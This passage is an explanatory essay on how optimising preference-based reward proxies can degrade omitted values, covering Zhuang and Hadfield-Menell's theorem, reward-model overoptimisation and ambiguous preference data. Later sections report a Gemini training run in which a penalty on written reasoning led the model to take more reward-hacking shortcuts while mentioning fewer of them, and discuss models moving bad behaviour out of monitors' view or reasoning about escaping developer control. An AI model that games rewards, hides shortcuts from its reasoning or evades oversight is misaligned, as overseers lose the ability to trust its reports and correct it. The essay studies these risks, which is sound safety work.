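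value = log₂(answer words) + log₂(doubt words) + log₂(warning words)

The comparisons reward only the answer and the doubts, so the proxy is the sum of the first two terms.

| Answer words | Doubt words | Warning words | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 256 | 10.00 | 18.00 |
| 64 | 64 | 192 | 12.00 | 19.58 |
| 107 | 107 | 106 | 13.48 | 20.21 |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 14.00 | 20.00 |
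| 152 | 152 | 16 | 14.50 | 18.50 |
| 156 | 156 | 8 | 14.57 | 17.57 |
| 160 | 159 | 1 | 14.63 | 14.63 |

At first the true value rises with the proxy, because the warnings were too long. After the third row, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Cutting the warnings from eight words to one raises the proxy by 0.06 points but lowers the true value by nearly three points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these four they put in the proxy, fully optimising it eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

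### When the loss is serious

An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if the omitted attribute can fall low enough and any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or very bad. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to the condition about extreme changes. That condition excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can clearly do harm there. It also holds in some cases where the proxy does no harm because the omitted attribute cannot fall far enough. For example, if a regulator required at least 16 words of warnings, the assistant would end up at 18.50, which is better than where it began.

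Neth proposes a simpler condition: at least one omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds if the legal minimum is eight words, but not if it is 16. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. Neither result shows how soon this will happen.

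For preference data, the most important assumption is that the robot can always trade an omitted attribute for a measured one. Suppose instead that doubts and warnings both come from a single trait, caution, so that the warnings are always half as long as the doubts. The assistant now scores highest on the proxy with about 160 words of answer, 107 of doubts and 53 of warnings. The true value is 19.8, even though nobody rewarded the warnings. If a model's behaviour varies along a few factors, comparisons about some behaviours can protect others in this way. But self-preservation fell outside the main factors in the studies of model behaviour, so comparisons about other traits may not protect against it.

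### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the more sweeping claim that omitting a single human value could leave the future worthless. He thinks this is true of more than one value, though not of every value. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored, which might spend the rest of time replaying one ideal experience. Another mind might seek the feeling of having made a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything.

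Whether losing one value ruins a future depends less on how many values there are than on how they combine. If a future's worth is the average of a thousand equally important qualities, losing one lowers it by 0.1%. If its worth is the product of those qualities, setting one to zero makes the worth zero. The medicine example is a product, because adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some human values combine this way, but they don't show how many.

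The main reply is that a pretrained language model has already learned something about the omitted dimensions. For example, it has learned about boredom, just as it has about elephants, so nobody needs to specify boredom from scratch. This answers the worry that human values are too complicated to write down.

But a model can understand a value without acting on it, and training can remove a value the model starts with if dropping it raises the reward. If the assistant starts with the best possible division of words and fully optimises the same proxy, it still ends up with one word of warnings. The reply works only if developers stop optimising early enough or if the omitted values are tied to the rewarded ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals for limiting optimisation power.

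### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. The other is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility a small increase adds per unit of resources used. In the medicine example, this is the value of one more word. At the start, an extra word of answer is worth eight times as much as an extra word of warning. By the third row they are worth about the same. After that, an extra word of warning is worth more, so warnings should be added to the proxy.

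They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes gives real improvements for a while, as long as the robot does not waste resources. If the person updates the proxy often enough, the improvements can continue until the sensitivities even out. This favours collecting preference comparisons in rounds, on the model's latest answers, rather than all at the beginning.

Neth points out that the remedy requires people to measure the attributes they left out for being hard to measure. A less demanding version is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse overall, then look for a better proxy. This does not guarantee the best outcome, and it assumes that people notice the decline and that the system lets them switch it off.

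### What more comparisons can fix

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how a reward model fails when developers optimise against it too hard, a problem called overoptimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised answers against a small model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they picked the best of several answers, the change in the large model's score followed

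D(α − βD)

where D measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's typical answers, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at D = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

More comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models did little better than guessing. Aouad and colleagues' later experiments also showed gains from more comparisons. Some researchers train several reward models and look for answers that score well on all of them, but Neth notes that the proxies can all miss the same feature.

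These tests concern errors that come from too little data. The large model's choices reflected everything that affected its scores, so more comparisons could supply the information the small models lacked. But if human judges never see a pair that differs in some quality, more comparisons of the same kind will not reveal how much the judges care about it.

A low average error can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one kind, which it rates ten points too high. If that kind makes up one in a million answers in the test data, the average error is 0.00001 points. A model trained to get the highest score may still give that kind of answer every time. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. A sufficiently low error guarantees a good outcome, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error,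 there are realistic datasets on which the optimised model can still do very badly. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour does not remove the problem.

Even a small reward error can be enough to keep an agent from its goal if the error applies in common situations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal, after which it must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the reward model gives M points for reaching the goal but mistakenly gives M/20 for each step spent at the stepping stone, and the full trip to the goal and back to the stepping stone takes much more than twenty steps, the agent scores more by staying at the stepping stone. A judge who gives an assistant a little credit for every test it runs on its code could make the same mistake.

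### Features that move together

Even when every comparison mentions a quality, its importance can remain unknown if it always appears alongside another quality. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude either that the patient values explanations or that the patient wants a family doctor.

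The researchers tested which conclusion language models draw by combining moral values, such as justice and avoiding harm, with superficial features, such as formal language. Each prompt described 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For instance, the user might always prefer a formal option that avoided harm to an informal one that promoted justice. The model then had to predict whether that user would choose an informal option that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. The benchmark has 12,000 such questions, set in fields such as law, finance and healthcare.

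Across nine models, the predictions followed the moral value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still scored below chance.

The user's choices cannot show whether the user cares about the value or the style. If each pair differs by one unit in both, the data reveals only the sum of the two weights, as with the single bluntness dial, but the test questions depend on their difference. The benchmark therefore measures what the models assume when the evidence is ambiguous. This weakens the reply to Yudkowsky, because the models tended to assume that the user cared about style even though pretraining had taught them about justice and harm. However, the models only read the choices in a prompt, and training on similar comparisons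 might have a different effect.

A few comparisons that separate the features would help a great deal. Suppose 5% of the comparisons pair the value with the opposite style. By the earlier formula, learning the difference between the weights to within about 0.1 takes 4,000 comparisons, of which 200 separate the features. If every comparison separates them, 200 are enough, but the developer has to know which features to separate.

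*Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a similar problem with recognising forks. A network that has learned from forks with three to five tines may fail on one with six, even if the material, angle and lighting are all familiar. An assistant might likewise behave well in familiar situations but badly when it meets an argument that it should escape its developer's control. The paper proposes adding decisions about whether to escape to the training data, in many contexts. This can backfire if the lesson conflicts with the rest of the model's training, because a model that reasons well might conclude that it had been misled about its goals.

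### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has given a real example of an omitted quality getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

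If signs of hacking fairly measure the number of shortcuts, these figures imply 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the wording of the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty caused the change. But Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

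The run fits the theorem well. The penalty covered what the model wrote about shortcuts but not whether it took them, and the model could change one without the other. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on that reasoning.

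### Moving bad behaviour elsewhere

Africa and Irving worry that the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. If developers found a thousand dimensions of behaviour and set each one correctly, training might push the bad behaviour into another thousand that they hadn't found. A model with a trillion parameters has plenty of room for this.

Leaving dimensions out of the data is not enough to make bad behaviour move into them, since most changes to a network's parameters have little effect on what it does. Bad behaviour is most likely to move when training still rewards it and penalises only its visible signs, as was probably the case in Google's run. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct directly, and far more of their independent tests improved than got worse. Bad behaviour therefore did not simply move to the things those tests measured, though it could have moved to something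 none of them measured.

The danger also depends on whether a model's persona accounts for all of its goal-directed behaviour, a question Marks and colleagues call exhaustiveness. If it does, correcting the persona should be enough. If the underlying network has goals of its own, or a separate mechanism selects which character to play, the model could behave badly even with a well-behaved persona. Africa and Irving add that the character in a model's reasoning may differ from the one in its answers, so pressure on either could move bad behaviour to the other.

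Africa and Irving recommend gentle measurement, which means keeping training pressure off the signals that developers use to see what a model is doing. For example, training a model to ignore a cue that invites flattery can make its written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. Where developers do train on a measurement, Africa and Irving recommend that it be coarse, and they cite work by Imran and colleagues in which training on overall statistics did better than training on each response.

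If developers penalise a model on 100,000 answers, each with a yes-or-no judgement, up to 100,000 bits of information about the test can influence the model. If they use the test only to choose the best of 32 finished versions, at most five bits can influence it, so the model has far less opportunity to adapt to the test's weaknesses.

Coarse measurement can miss serious harm, because a model can meet a target for its overall failure rate even if its failures happen in the conversations where they do the most harm.

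### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its coding tasks because cheating raises its reward. Developers could train three copies of it with that reward still in place. They would penalise the first copy for each sign of cheating on ten chosen measures, adjust the second using only its overall rate of cheating on those measures, and leave the third uncorrected. They would keep ten other measures out of training, including inspections of the finished code that don't rely on what the model writes about it.

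If training has changed the character behind the cheating, the ten unused measures should improve along with the others, but if it has only moved the cheating, they should stay the same or get worse. With 1,000 tasks for each copy, a cheating rate of 20% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 10% would be easy to detect. Under Africa and Irving's proposal, the copy adjusted by its overall rate should show less hidden cheating than the copy penalised for each sign.

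Developers could also test for exhaustiveness by taking a copy that has stopped cheating and rewarding it for cheating again, while blocking the activation directions that control its persona, as Nadaf did for emergent misalignment. They would also need to check that the blocked model can still learn new, honest coding tasks, because Nadaf's block prevented the model from learning even the narrow task.

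If cheating returned with lying and other signs of bad character, the developers had probably missed some of the persona's directions. If it returned alone, that would be evidence of a route to cheating outside the persona. If it did not return, they would need to repeat the test with longer training and larger models, because the theorem concerns what happens when optimisation continues to the end.
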